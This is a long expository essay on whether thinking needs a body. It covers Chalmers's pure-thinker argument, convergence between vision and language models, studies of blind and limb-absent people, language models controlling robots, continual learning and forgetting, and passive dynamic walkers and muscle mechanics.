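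Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and cannot form mental images. It might think only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and eventually proving that there are infinitely many primes. This description seems to contain no contradiction, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific obstacle. He then looks for obstacles. If all concepts consisted partly of sensory experience, a pure thinker could have none, but he thinks the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some concepts do. The concept of red plausibly depends on seeing, while the concept of two probably does not. He gives the same answer to theories that all thought involves the body or action.

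A thinker without senses or a body could not fully grasp red, pain or loudness, know how to ride a bicycle, or use "this" and "that" for things in front of it. But it could learn much else through language. Someone who reads that Obama was president and came from Hawaii can think about Obama without having met him, because the name is connected to him through other speakers. Chalmers sees no reason why a language model could not refer to things in the same way, if it can think at all, which he does not try to prove. Harnad wanted a base of symbols connected to the system's own senses, but on Chalmers's account other people's senses can provide the connection. Nagarjuna also starts from the fact that language models depend on other people's words, but treats it as a defect.

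Many philosophers doubt that being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. Before chemists worked out what water is, people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O. Chalmers allows that thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that ties it to the senses, but he knows of no convincing candidate. Enactivists would suggest that thinking depends on having something at stake, because otherwise a being has no reason to judge anything. Even if thought without senses is possible, that gives an engineer little guidance. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think, so someone who wants to rebuild the architecture could accept his whole argument and still hold that a body is the only practical way to produce thought.

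In one of the papers he answers, from 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a test in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. One of them then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it had never connected the words to bears or sticks. Today's language models give sensible advice on such questions, so the test no longer provides evidence against them. They have also learned from the writing of millions of people, including descriptions of how sticks break, whereas the octopus had only the messages of two.

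### Whether pictures and text lead to the same place

A language model's lack of senses would matter less if models trained on text and models trained on pictures represented the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these representations become more alike as the models get larger. The name comes from Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

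They compared vision models with language models on photographs that have captions. For each pair i, they found the k photographs that the vision model places closest to photograph i, and the k captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists:

m_i = |N_k(photo i) ∩ N_k(caption i)| / k

If k is 10 and a photograph of a kettle shares two of its ten nearest neighbours with its caption, the score is 0.2. With about a thousand photo-caption pairs, unrelated models would average roughly 0.01. Larger and better language models matched the vision models more closely, and the best scores reached about 0.16. That is far above chance, but more than four in five neighbours still differed, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the match is strong.

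Their explanation is that many kinds of training reward a model for learning which things occur together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity a model assigns to two things a and b approaches

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

apart from a constant. P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a, b) is how often both occur together. If kettles appear in 1% of scenes, stoves in 5% and both in 0.8%, they occur together 16 times as often as chance would produce, and K is about 2.8. Photographs and sentences come from the same world, so both should yield similar values of K. The argument holds only as far as the two kinds of data record the same things, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Text and photographs both contain very little about grip force or muscle tension. Huh and colleagues also noted that robotics did not yet show the convergence they saw in vision and language, and *Platonic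 Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions.

Researchers disagree about how much the measurements prove. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger networks score higher on similarity partly because of their size. After correcting for this, they found that most of the agreement about overall layout disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

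*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more damaging problem for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones only 0.612. Some of the resemblance must therefore come from the shared transformer design. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and was strongest on problems the models got wrong.

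*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, correlation alone cannot show whether it represents only horses or both horses and dimly lit cows. This could remain unclear even if two networks responded alike. The paper suggests looking at what the network uses the representation for, which makes action relevant again. Convergence is therefore reasonable evidence that text contains much of the structure found in pictures, but almost no evidence about what a body provides.

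### Words for smells and movements

Studies of particular words show where text falls short. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how far people experience a thing through senses such as touch, smell or hearing, or how far it involves moving a part of the body, such as the hand, foot or mouth. The human ratings came from two surveys with more than 4,000 participants in total.

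The models matched people best on non-sensory features, less well on sensory ones and worst on motor ones. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. This fits the additive view's prediction that adding a kind of data narrows the gap for the related features. However, the models with image training were also newer and differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

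A model has no body, so when it rates how much people experience "pedal" with the foot, it is estimating what people would answer. The result shows that text, or at least the use these models made of it, conveys bodily features less well than emotional ones, but it cannot establish whether the models understand "pedal" in the sense Chalmers and Harnad argue about.

"This" and "that" are a sharper test because the right choice depends on where the speaker is. A cup within reach is "this cup", and a cup across the room is "that cup". Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, collected 6,400 responses from 320 native speakers of English and Chinese. English speakers reliably separated near from far but had trouble taking another person's point of view. Chinese speakers switched points of view easily and tolerated more ambiguity about distant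 objects. Five leading language models failed to grasp the contrast between near and far and showed no difference between the languages, reasoning in Chinese as if it were English.

The failure on near and far fits Chalmers's list of what a being without senses would lack. The other finding is harder to explain by the lack of a body. Chinese and English speakers have the same kind of body but use these words differently, so part of the skill is a convention that children learn from other speakers. A model that had learned the Chinese convention from Chinese text would have shown a difference without a body. The difference was probably missing because so much of the training text is in English.

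### People born without a sense or a limb

Studying people born without a sense or a limb is one way to test what experience a concept needs. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When an adult told her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. To her, looking meant exploring with her hands, so she had connected the word to her own body, though not in the way her parents had.

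Colour is a harder case, because touch gives no access to it. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked adults blind from birth about the colours of things. The blind participants agreed with sighted ones less often about an object's particular colour, but both groups reasoned in the same way about why things have the colours they do. They expected two stop signs to match, because the colour has a purpose, and two cars to differ. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, blind adults knew more about the shapes of animals than about their colours, even though a colour is easier to put into a sentence. They apparently inferred these facts from what they knew about kinds of animal rather than repeating phrases they had heard.

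These results support Chalmers's claim that language can convey a partial but useful concept. They do not show that someone could manage without any senses, since every participant could touch, hear and move. Someone who thinks the architecture must be rebuilt could argue that Kelli attached the words to a rich bodily model of the world, and that a text-trained transformer cannot do this.

Some theories hold that thought is built from one's own movements. If people recognise an action by silently rehearsing it in their own motor system, those born without arms should struggle to recognise hand actions. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones, and found that they recognised, predicted and remembered hand actions as well as other people did. Nagarjuna and Karnam expect agents with different anatomies to form different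 models of the same world, but these tests detected no such difference. The participants had other limbs to act with, though, and had watched hands all their lives, so the study is evidence against tying a concept to one particular limb but leaves open whether some body is necessary.

The closest evidence on adding a sense to a finished system comes from a study of children who gained sight late. Richard Held, the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha and others tested five children in India who had been blind from birth and then had eye surgery. Within days of the operation, the children felt a toy shape and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right only 58% of the time, little better than guessing, although they could match shapes almost perfectly by touch alone and well by sight alone. They had to learn to connect the new sense to the old one, but some improved greatly within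 days, without special training. This is encouraging for adding cameras and hands to a system that already has concepts, but the children's concepts came from years of handling things, while a language model's came from text.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models now control robots, often without any training for the task. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, each model writes and runs code to control a Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode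 with any laundry in the washing machine.

In every navigation episode, every model also walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Claude plays robotics* that no current model could control a humanoid without a pretrained controller, a separate network that turns simple commands into joint movements. Without one, no model ever got a simulated G1 up from the floor. If a similar controller kept the robot balanced in the navigation episodes, the perfect walking score measures the models' navigation, and the bodily skill belongs to the controller.

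*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of action without such help. GPT-6 Astra had 50 attempts at each of 42 tasks in the simulated part of RoboDojo, the benchmark whose real-robot results were so poor in July. At every turn the model received three camera pictures and the positions of the arms, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software without any learning worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials on average, more than any of the 40 trained robot-control models on the public list, the best of which was DM0.5.

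| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Results differed even more on individual tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, against 4.7% for the best trained model. But it built a tower in 2% of trials, against 78.7% for the best trained model, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which another model did in 59.3% of trials. In one tower trial, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Zhang and colleagues caution that such failures could come from poor vision or the way the model sends commands, as well as from missing physical knowledge. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the trained models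 did not.

Newer results suggest that the weak points can improve. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success in three months.

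These results most weaken the idea that a system without a bodily history can do nothing sensible with a body. Chalmers's essay anticipated part of this by citing research in which engineers adapted a language model's representations for action with only brief further training. But the results don't show that text alone taught Astra to act. GPT-5.5, with the same controls and software, succeeded in only 0.88% of Zhang and colleagues' trials, so reading about blocks and towers is not enough. Something else changed between the two models, and it may have been better spatial reasoning, since OpenAI also presented Astra as much better at building three-dimensional models on a computer.

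Astra's skill may also have come from robot data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队，将机器人研究并入通用模型体系以加快研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI had run a robot data laboratory in San Francisco since February 2025, with about 100 people recording in three shifts. If some of those recordings went into Astra's training, Astra is an example of successfully adding robot data to a transformer, and no longer one of action without bodily training. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reports that the company moved its robotics researchers to other teams in November, as its general models started to run robots. Either origin fits the additive view, but Chalmers's view gains more support if the recordings played no part.

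Rebuilders can point to what the tests leave out, above all the need to act in real time. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a 30-second walk that required 250 calls to the model, each lasting 39.86 seconds on average. The simulation paused during every call, so the walk took about two and three-quarter hours. An animal has to keep its balance while it decides on its next step. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is also too big to run on the robot itself, so the robot would need a small local model for when the connection fails.

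Phillip Isola, a co-author of the Platonic hypothesis, expects engineers to overcome such delays. In *Robot-Use Agents* he suggests that language models may soon be able to use any physical robot as they now use digital tools. Using a tool differs from having a body, because a person can put down a hammer and lose nothing, whereas losing a hand changes what that person can perceive and do. A model that controls a humanoid in the morning and a crane in the afternoon has sensorimotor embodiment while it is connected, but it has no body of its own for its concepts to be relative to. Chalmers and the enactivists disagree about whether that matters for understanding, and a score of 61 out of 100 is consistent with either view.

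### What robot training does to general understanding

If understanding grows out of action, training on a robot's experience should improve a model at tasks other than movement. Earlier results with images are discouraging. OpenAI gave exams such as those for law school to versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images, and Chalmers notes that the two scored about the same. He argues that seeing should not help a powerful model with text tasks if the same information is available in words.

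Experience of acting can help a language model with related tasks. In 2023 Jiannan Xiang and colleagues let software agents pursue goals and explore at random in a simulated house. They turned the records into text, such as which steps complete a chore and where an object ended up, and trained language models on it. Results on 18 related tasks rose by 64% on average, and a model with six billion weights matched or beat the much larger ChatGPT on many of them. The training penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier abilities, which preserved the models' general language skills. The gain shows that records of acting contain facts that ordinary text leaves out. But the models received those facts as words, so Chalmers could also cite the result in support of his view.

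Large language models seem able to train on robot data with little loss of language ability. Google's PaLM-E, also from 2023, was a language model further trained on pictures and robots' plans. On general language tests, the version with 12 billion weights scored 87% lower than the model it started from, while the version with 562 billion weights scored only 4% lower. The robot data consisted of steps written in words, and other software produced the low-level movements.

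Training on movement data can weaken a model's other abilities. The 2025 paper ChatVLA reported that robot-control models trained only on robot recordings had lost nearly all their ability to answer questions about pictures. Much of the ability returned quickly when the researchers added ordinary picture questions back into the training, so they concluded that the knowledge was still there but training had broken the links to it. To prevent the loss, they trained on movement first and added the questions later, with partly separate weights for each. Like the barrier between a pretrained model and its action expert, this method keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that acting will deepen what a model knows.

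General understanding does not reliably carry over to movement either. A 2026 comparison called VLM4VLA put different vision-language models into the same simple robot-control design. Starting from a pretrained model always helped, but a model's scores on general tests poorly predicted how well the robot performed. Astra, however, is both far more capable than GPT-5.5 in general and far better at moving objects. The results may differ because Astra reasons in words and pictures before each movement, so it can use what it has learned, while a robot-control model trained to imitate recordings has to turn a picture into joint angles within a fraction of a second.

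## Whether a trained transformer can keep changing in use

Someone who practises with a new tool is usually better with it the next day because practice has changed the connections in their brain. Conversations don't change a transformer's weights. Companies update the weights in separate training runs, so the model people use has stopped learning in this sense. gnowgi argues that in a person, acting constantly revises what the situation means, and the revised meaning guides the next action, so living and learning are one process.

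Nagarjuna and Karnam concede that a transformer's activations also change in use, and that fine-tuning (training a finished model further) changes it in another way. They therefore define the difference more narrowly, as "an opponent, body-anchored substrate that reconfigures in use".

That line probably can't be tested. Nagarjuna and Karnam pair most rival theories with a measurement that could decide against one side, such as their prediction about two robots mapping the same room. For language models, they instead state that an agent made of opposed elements reconfigures them in use, and that a system trained on words has no such elements to reconfigure. No experiment could contradict this, because it follows from the definitions. Their own simulations would also have difficulty passing a demanding version of the test. The quantities that change in them are alert energy, which drains away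 within seconds, and an estimate that each new reading overwrites. Both are more like a transformer's activations than like the lasting changes that practice makes in a person's brain.

The line would become a prediction if it specified something that a body of opposed elements can do but an ordinary robot with an adaptive controller cannot. Coping with an injury or an unfamiliar load is an obvious candidate, but robots with fixed weights have become good at both.

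### Adapting with fixed weights

Robots could recover from damage long before transformers controlled them. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that kept several candidate models of its own body. It made the movements for which the models' predictions differed most and dropped the models that predicted wrongly. When the researchers shortened one leg, the robot worked out the change and found a new gait. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot that had about 13,000 gaits stored from simulation. In under two minutes, the robot found a gait that worked by trying promising ones.

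Newer controllers don't use an explicit search. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one transformer in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, without giving it a description of the robot's body. Each training episode could contain several attempts with the same body. The transformer's memory lasted from one attempt to the next, and the reward covered the whole episode, so a transformer that used an early fall to infer what body it had would score better afterwards.

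The controller acts 50 times a second, so a full history quickly becomes too long for attention to process. Liu and colleagues cut the history into segments of 128 steps. While the network processes one segment, each layer also reads stored activations from the segment before it. Those activations contain information from even earlier segments, so each added layer lets the network reach one segment further back. With six layers, the memory covers at most 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

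In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested the network on ten real robot designs that were not in the training set. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 at once and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained for each robot separately averaged 0.99. The team then locked one knee of a real quadruped as it walked, and it learned to walk on the other three legs in two to three seconds, although no robot in training had three legs. After they cut off a real quadruped's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before learning to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A real two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The tests on real robots were demonstrations without success rates. Training the network took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for one robot.

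Liu and colleagues also looked at the network's activations as it controlled four simulated humanoids. The activations were nearly alike in the first second, but by five seconds each body had its own cluster. During movement, the network had formed an internal state specific to the body it was controlling. That comes close to something body-anchored that reconfigures in use. It lacks only the opposed elements, since these robots have ordinary motors that turn both ways.

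Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used two networks. The first estimates the range and strength of every joint and the mass of the trunk from the last 20 time steps (0.4 seconds). The second, whose weights stay fixed, selects movements to suit those estimates. They tested the system on a real 15.7-kilogram quadruped robot, with ten trials per condition.

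| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One front leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed half the time with the heavier load and more often with a nearly locked leg. The trials were also short, and even in the best condition the robot averaged only 2.4 metres of walking. In simulation the method did better than a controller of LocoFormer's kind, which turns the history directly into movements. However, it can only register the kinds of change its designers listed, and these don't include a worn foot that slips.

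Handling objects raises a similar problem, because a heavy payload or a stiff rope changes what a movement achieves. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, describes RopeFormer, which uses a record of earlier swings to adjust how it whips an unfamiliar rope. According to the survey, a robot must distinguish a change in its body or load from a change in what someone wants. For instance, a robot copying a person's slow, careful demonstration should still move slowly when its load gets lighter.

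### Written lessons and demonstrations

A general-purpose language model can adapt through a written record. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. Without a record of its previous steps, it succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts. With its earlier observations, movements and results in the input, it succeeded in 19. Adding a planner and a module that writes down lessons, with the evidence for each and the situations where it applies, raised the total to 23. The four additional successes could be luck, so most of the demonstrated benefit came from the record of previous steps.

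Other models benefited less. In nine attempts at picking up cable ties, keys and a small hex key, the history took Astra from no successes to eight, Claude Opus 5.5 from none to four, and GPT-5.6 Sol from one to none. A record therefore helps only if the model can use it. The lessons are also stored outside the network, like the notes that models kept in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test. Words work well for recording that a drawer sticks, but poorly for recording how hard to pull it.

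A robot can also take a demonstration as its input. Skild AI's S1 model turns a video of a task into movements. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that S1 succeeded 66% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training, some of them ten minutes long, while an equivalent model that received instructions in words succeeded 9% of the time. Skild AI has published neither a paper nor the weights, so the comparison is hard to check.

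The Rundown AI reports a result from the company Generalist that compares changing a robot model's input with changing its weights. Given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as input, with no change to its weights, GEN-1.5 averaged 59% on ten short, simple tasks. Ten small weight adjustments, based on five minutes of data, raised the average to 83%.

### Changing weights while the robot works

Updating billions of weights after every attempt takes a lot of computation, and a few hours of practice provide little data for so many. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, who work at Physical Intelligence, therefore freeze the large robot-control model and train two small networks beside it. They first train a compressor that reduces the large model's activations to one short vector. From this vector and the robot's joint readings, a network called the critic estimates how well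 a proposed chunk of movement will turn out. A network called the actor edits the chunk that the large model proposes. Training adjusts the actor to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the current situation, a is the edited chunk, ã is the large model's proposal and Q is the critic's estimate. A larger β keeps the edited chunk closer to the proposal. Suppose the large model proposes moving a plug 2 millimetres to the right, and the critic's estimate is highest at 5 millimetres and falls with the square of the distance from there. With β = 1 the actor should move the plug 3.5 millimetres, and with β = 0.5 it should move it 4. The critic learns from a person's verdict of success or failure at the end of each attempt, using temporal-difference learning, the method behind Sutton's approach.

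The small networks update hundreds of times a second on the robot itself. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practiced plugging in an Ethernet cable for two hours, which produced 15 minutes of robot data. The median insertion then took 66 time steps, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for people steering the robot and 228 for the original model. *RL Token* reports that the robot also learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it, which none of the demonstrations had shown. On a difficult screw-driving task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

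The robots also plugged in a charger, which every model failed to do in Chen and colleagues' July test. That test covered a different set of models and did not allow this kind of practice. Xu and colleagues had first given the large model one to ten hours of demonstrations of each task. During practice, a person decided when the small networks should take over and could steer the robot out of trouble. The small networks improved a phase of 5 to 20 seconds in each task, and the large model learned nothing from the practice. The method fits the additive view well, but it is a far narrower form of learning than an animal's.

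### Learning from successes and failures

Physical Intelligence has also retrained the whole model on a robot's own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, let robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, while people recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes corrected mistakes. A second network learned to predict how many time steps remained before success. The training program used these predictions to judge each action by its advantage:

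A = (r₁ + … + r_N) + V(later) − V(now)

Each step has a reward r of −1, and V is the negative of the predicted number of remaining steps, so a higher value is better. Failed attempts get a large extra penalty. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, which means the robot progressed faster than predicted. If the robot instead spills the coffee beans and the prediction rises to 420, the advantage is −70.

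The training program labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. It then trains the robot-control model to imitate all the actions, with the label included as text in the input. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that turned out well in the training data. Bad attempts are also useful for training, because they teach the model which movements go with the negative label.

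Successful attempts per hour more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Two rounds of 300 attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no human corrections, raised successful folds per hour by 50%. A robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

However, the robots do not learn while they are working. The team collects a batch of attempts, stops to retrain the model and sends the new version back to the robots. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift. The robots' experience therefore accumulates in a dataset, which the team uses to train a new specialist each time. They chose batches for convenience and regard continuous learning as future work.

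Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a commercial service that also separates training from use. Customers upload data, start a fine-tuning job and then run the resulting model through the company's servers. Safety is one reason for this separation. *WCM* (2026), on reinforcement learning for robot arms, avoids methods that need fresh attempts from every new version of the controller, because real data is scarce and trial movements can damage the motors. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot skill to come from large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. If he is right, a robot may need to learn little in use, because its training will already have covered most of what it meets.

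### Forgetting

Engineers also keep weights fixed because new training can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. As the network learned the second set, it forgot the first. Every fact in such a network depends on many shared weights, and the loss in the second round of training measures only errors on the new sums. Backpropagation therefore changes the weights to reduce those errors, even when the changes make the network worse at the old sums.

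One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, as RT-2 does with its questions about web pictures. This works well, but someone has to store the old data and pay to train on it again. Another is to protect the weights that matter most for old tasks. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i is a weight's present value, θ_i* is its value after the old task, and F_i measures how much the old task depends on it. λ sets the strength of the protection. A weight with a high F_i behaves as if a stiff spring held it in place, while the others remain free to learn. The drawback is that a network with many skills to protect has fewer free weights left.

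A network must keep its ability to learn as well as its old skills. In 2024 work by Sutton and his colleagues, a network learned thousands of image-classification tasks in turn. Its accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the two-thousandth, about the level of a single-layer network. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented most of the decline, so continual learning may need a modest change to the learning rule rather than a new kind of body.

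The robot systems mostly avoid forgetting by limiting what can change. Xu and colleagues freeze the large model, while Amin and colleagues train a separate specialist for each task. Both approaches work, but neither produces a single network that learns new skills through use while keeping its old ones.

### How animals compare

Animals adapt quickly to some changes. A cockroach that loses its middle legs almost immediately changes the order in which it moves the others. Someone who lifts an unexpectedly heavy object starts to correct their grip within about a tenth of a second, and usually applies the right force on the next lift. Larger changes take longer. People need around ten minutes to walk evenly on a treadmill whose two belts run at different speeds. Most dogs walk on three legs within days of an amputation, but many need up to a month to adapt fully.

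LocoFormer adjusted to a locked knee in two to three seconds, which looks better than the days the dog needs. But the dog is also recovering from surgery, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the robot moved as well as an undamaged one. The robot had also trained with 100,000 other bodies in simulation, which is a fair advantage if evolution gave the dog something comparable.

Animals still retain what they learn better than transformers do. In the 1990s Reza Shadmehr and colleagues had people reach for targets while a machine pushed their hand sideways. Those who learned to compensate still had much of the skill five months later. Learning to compensate for the opposite push straight afterwards disrupted the first skill, but learning it four hours later did not. People suffer interference too, and their brains need time to make a new skill secure.

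In 2006 Maurice Smith, Ali Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr explained such results with two learning processes that run side by side. After each movement, each process updates its correction x from the error e:

x(next) = A·x + B·e

The fast process corrects about a fifth of the error after each movement (B = 0.21) but retains only 59% of what it has learned from one movement to the next (A = 0.59). The slow process corrects 2% of the error (B = 0.02) and retains 99.2% (A = 0.992). After ten movements with no error to learn from, the fast process keeps about 0.5% of what it had learned and the slow process about 92%.

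In this comparison, LocoFormer's activations correspond to the fast process, and changes to weights correspond to the slow one. The activations adapt within seconds, but their content is gone 18 seconds later. If the same knee locked the next day, the robot would have to find its three-legged gait again. The two processes are also distinct in animals, so changing quickly without lasting effects does not in itself make a system unlike a living one.

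For walking robots, the difference in speed has largely closed, at least for changes within reach of their training. Robots can also make lasting improvements through practice, but only in selected skills and with people judging the attempts and running the training. The remaining task is to combine the two, so that a robot that finds a gait in three seconds still has it a month later, after learning other things without an engineer's help. That requires a better rule for storing experience, and none of the evidence suggests that the rule would need opposed muscles.

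## How much of skill lies in the body's physics

A robot has less to learn and remember if its body does part of the job. Roboticists call this contribution morphological computation. Their standard example is a pair of motorless legs that can walk down a slope. McGeer (1990) worked out why such legs settle into a steady walk in *Passive Dynamic Walking*.

### Walking without a controller

McGeer starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim. It rolls from spoke to spoke, and each time a new spoke hits the ground, the wheel keeps only a share η of its rotational speed:

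η = 1 − (1 − cos 2α) / (1 + ρ²)

Here 2α is the angle between neighbouring spokes, and ρ measures how far the wheel's mass spreads from the hub, as a fraction of the spoke's length. With spokes 34 degrees apart and ρ = 0.5, the wheel keeps 86% of its speed at each collision. On level ground it soon stops. On a slope, gravity adds the same amount of energy at every step, while each collision removes a fixed share of the wheel's kinetic energy. So, without any measurement of its speed, a wheel that rolls too fast loses more energy than it gains and slows down, while one that rolls too slowly speeds up, provided it can still tip over the next spoke.

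To turn the wheel into a walker, McGeer kept two spokes as legs, hinged them at the hip and gave each a curved foot. The standing leg rolls forward over its foot while the other leg swings like a pendulum. When the swinging leg lands, the legs change roles. In the idealised version, a step always takes about 65% of the pendulum's full period, so the walker goes faster by taking longer steps at the same rhythm. The pendulum motion sets the timing of the swing, which a controller would otherwise have to do.

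McGeer's test machine, with legs about half a metre long, walked at 0.46 metres per second down a 2.5% slope. He calculated that a disturbance to its speed would shrink by 30% with each step, leaving about 17% after five. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) kept the human-like knees of some of McGeer's models and added specially curved feet, a springy heel and arms with mechanically limited movement. A knee that cannot bend backwards locks the leg straight in time to carry the weight, without a motor. The 2001 machine weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked at 0.51 metres per second down a 3.1-degree slope. Descending 2.8 centimetres each second supplied all of its 1.3 watts.

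Passive walkers, which have no motors, cannot stand still, climb or turn. In 2005 Collins, Ruina and others showed that walkers with similar legs and small motors could cross flat ground. One of them used about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a person does, roughly a sixteenth of the estimate for Honda's humanoid ASIMO, though ASIMO could also climb stairs.

### Whether the legs compute

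Researchers who agree that bodies matter disagree about whether such a walker computes anything. In 2025 Alexandre Pitti and colleagues proposed using information theory to explain why animals have the bodies they do and to design better robots. They apply the principle of entropy maximisation, which favours signals with as much information and as little repetition as possible.

Hoffmann, who with Patni called today's robots weakly embodied, disagrees in *The body is not there to compute* (2025). He regards the walker as physics, and argues that if it computes, so does everything else. Engineers have built bodies that do compute, including a robot whose movements work out a logical function and soft structures, resembling octopus arms, that reproduce the behaviour of equations. Hoffmann considers these demonstrations rather than practical technology. In his view, animals have nervous systems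 for computing, while their bodies evolved for survival, "to robustly act in the world with minimal energy expenditure".

Hoffmann accepts that efficient coding may explain much about the senses, such as the eyes of insects. For movement, he thinks the principle would do harm because it would remove spare capacity. A human arm can move in seven independent ways, one more than it needs to place and turn the hand, and the spare one lets a person swing the elbow around an obstacle while keeping the hand still. He would instead judge a design by how well the robot does its task, and use reinforcement learning to find movements that exploit the body.

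The name makes no difference to how the walker behaves, but the argument about spare capacity affects design. A joint with two opposed muscles has one more actuator than it needs to reach an angle. The second muscle adds control over how firmly the joint holds that angle.

### Muscles against motors

A muscle pulls harder when something stretches it and less hard as it shortens. Near the middle of its range, a simplified version of its behaviour is

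F = aF₀(1 + κx + νẋ)

where a is the muscle's activation, F₀ its pull at full activation, x how far something has stretched it and ẋ how fast. κ and ν are constants. Suppose both muscles of a pair are equally active and attach at a distance r from the joint's centre. If a knock turns the joint by an angle θ, one muscle stretches by rθ and the other shortens by the same amount. Subtracting their pulls gives a turning force back towards the starting angle:

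T = 2aF₀r²(κθ + νθ̇)

The κ term acts as a spring and the ν term as a brake. Both take effect before a nerve signal could travel to the spinal cord and back, and both double when muscle activation doubles.

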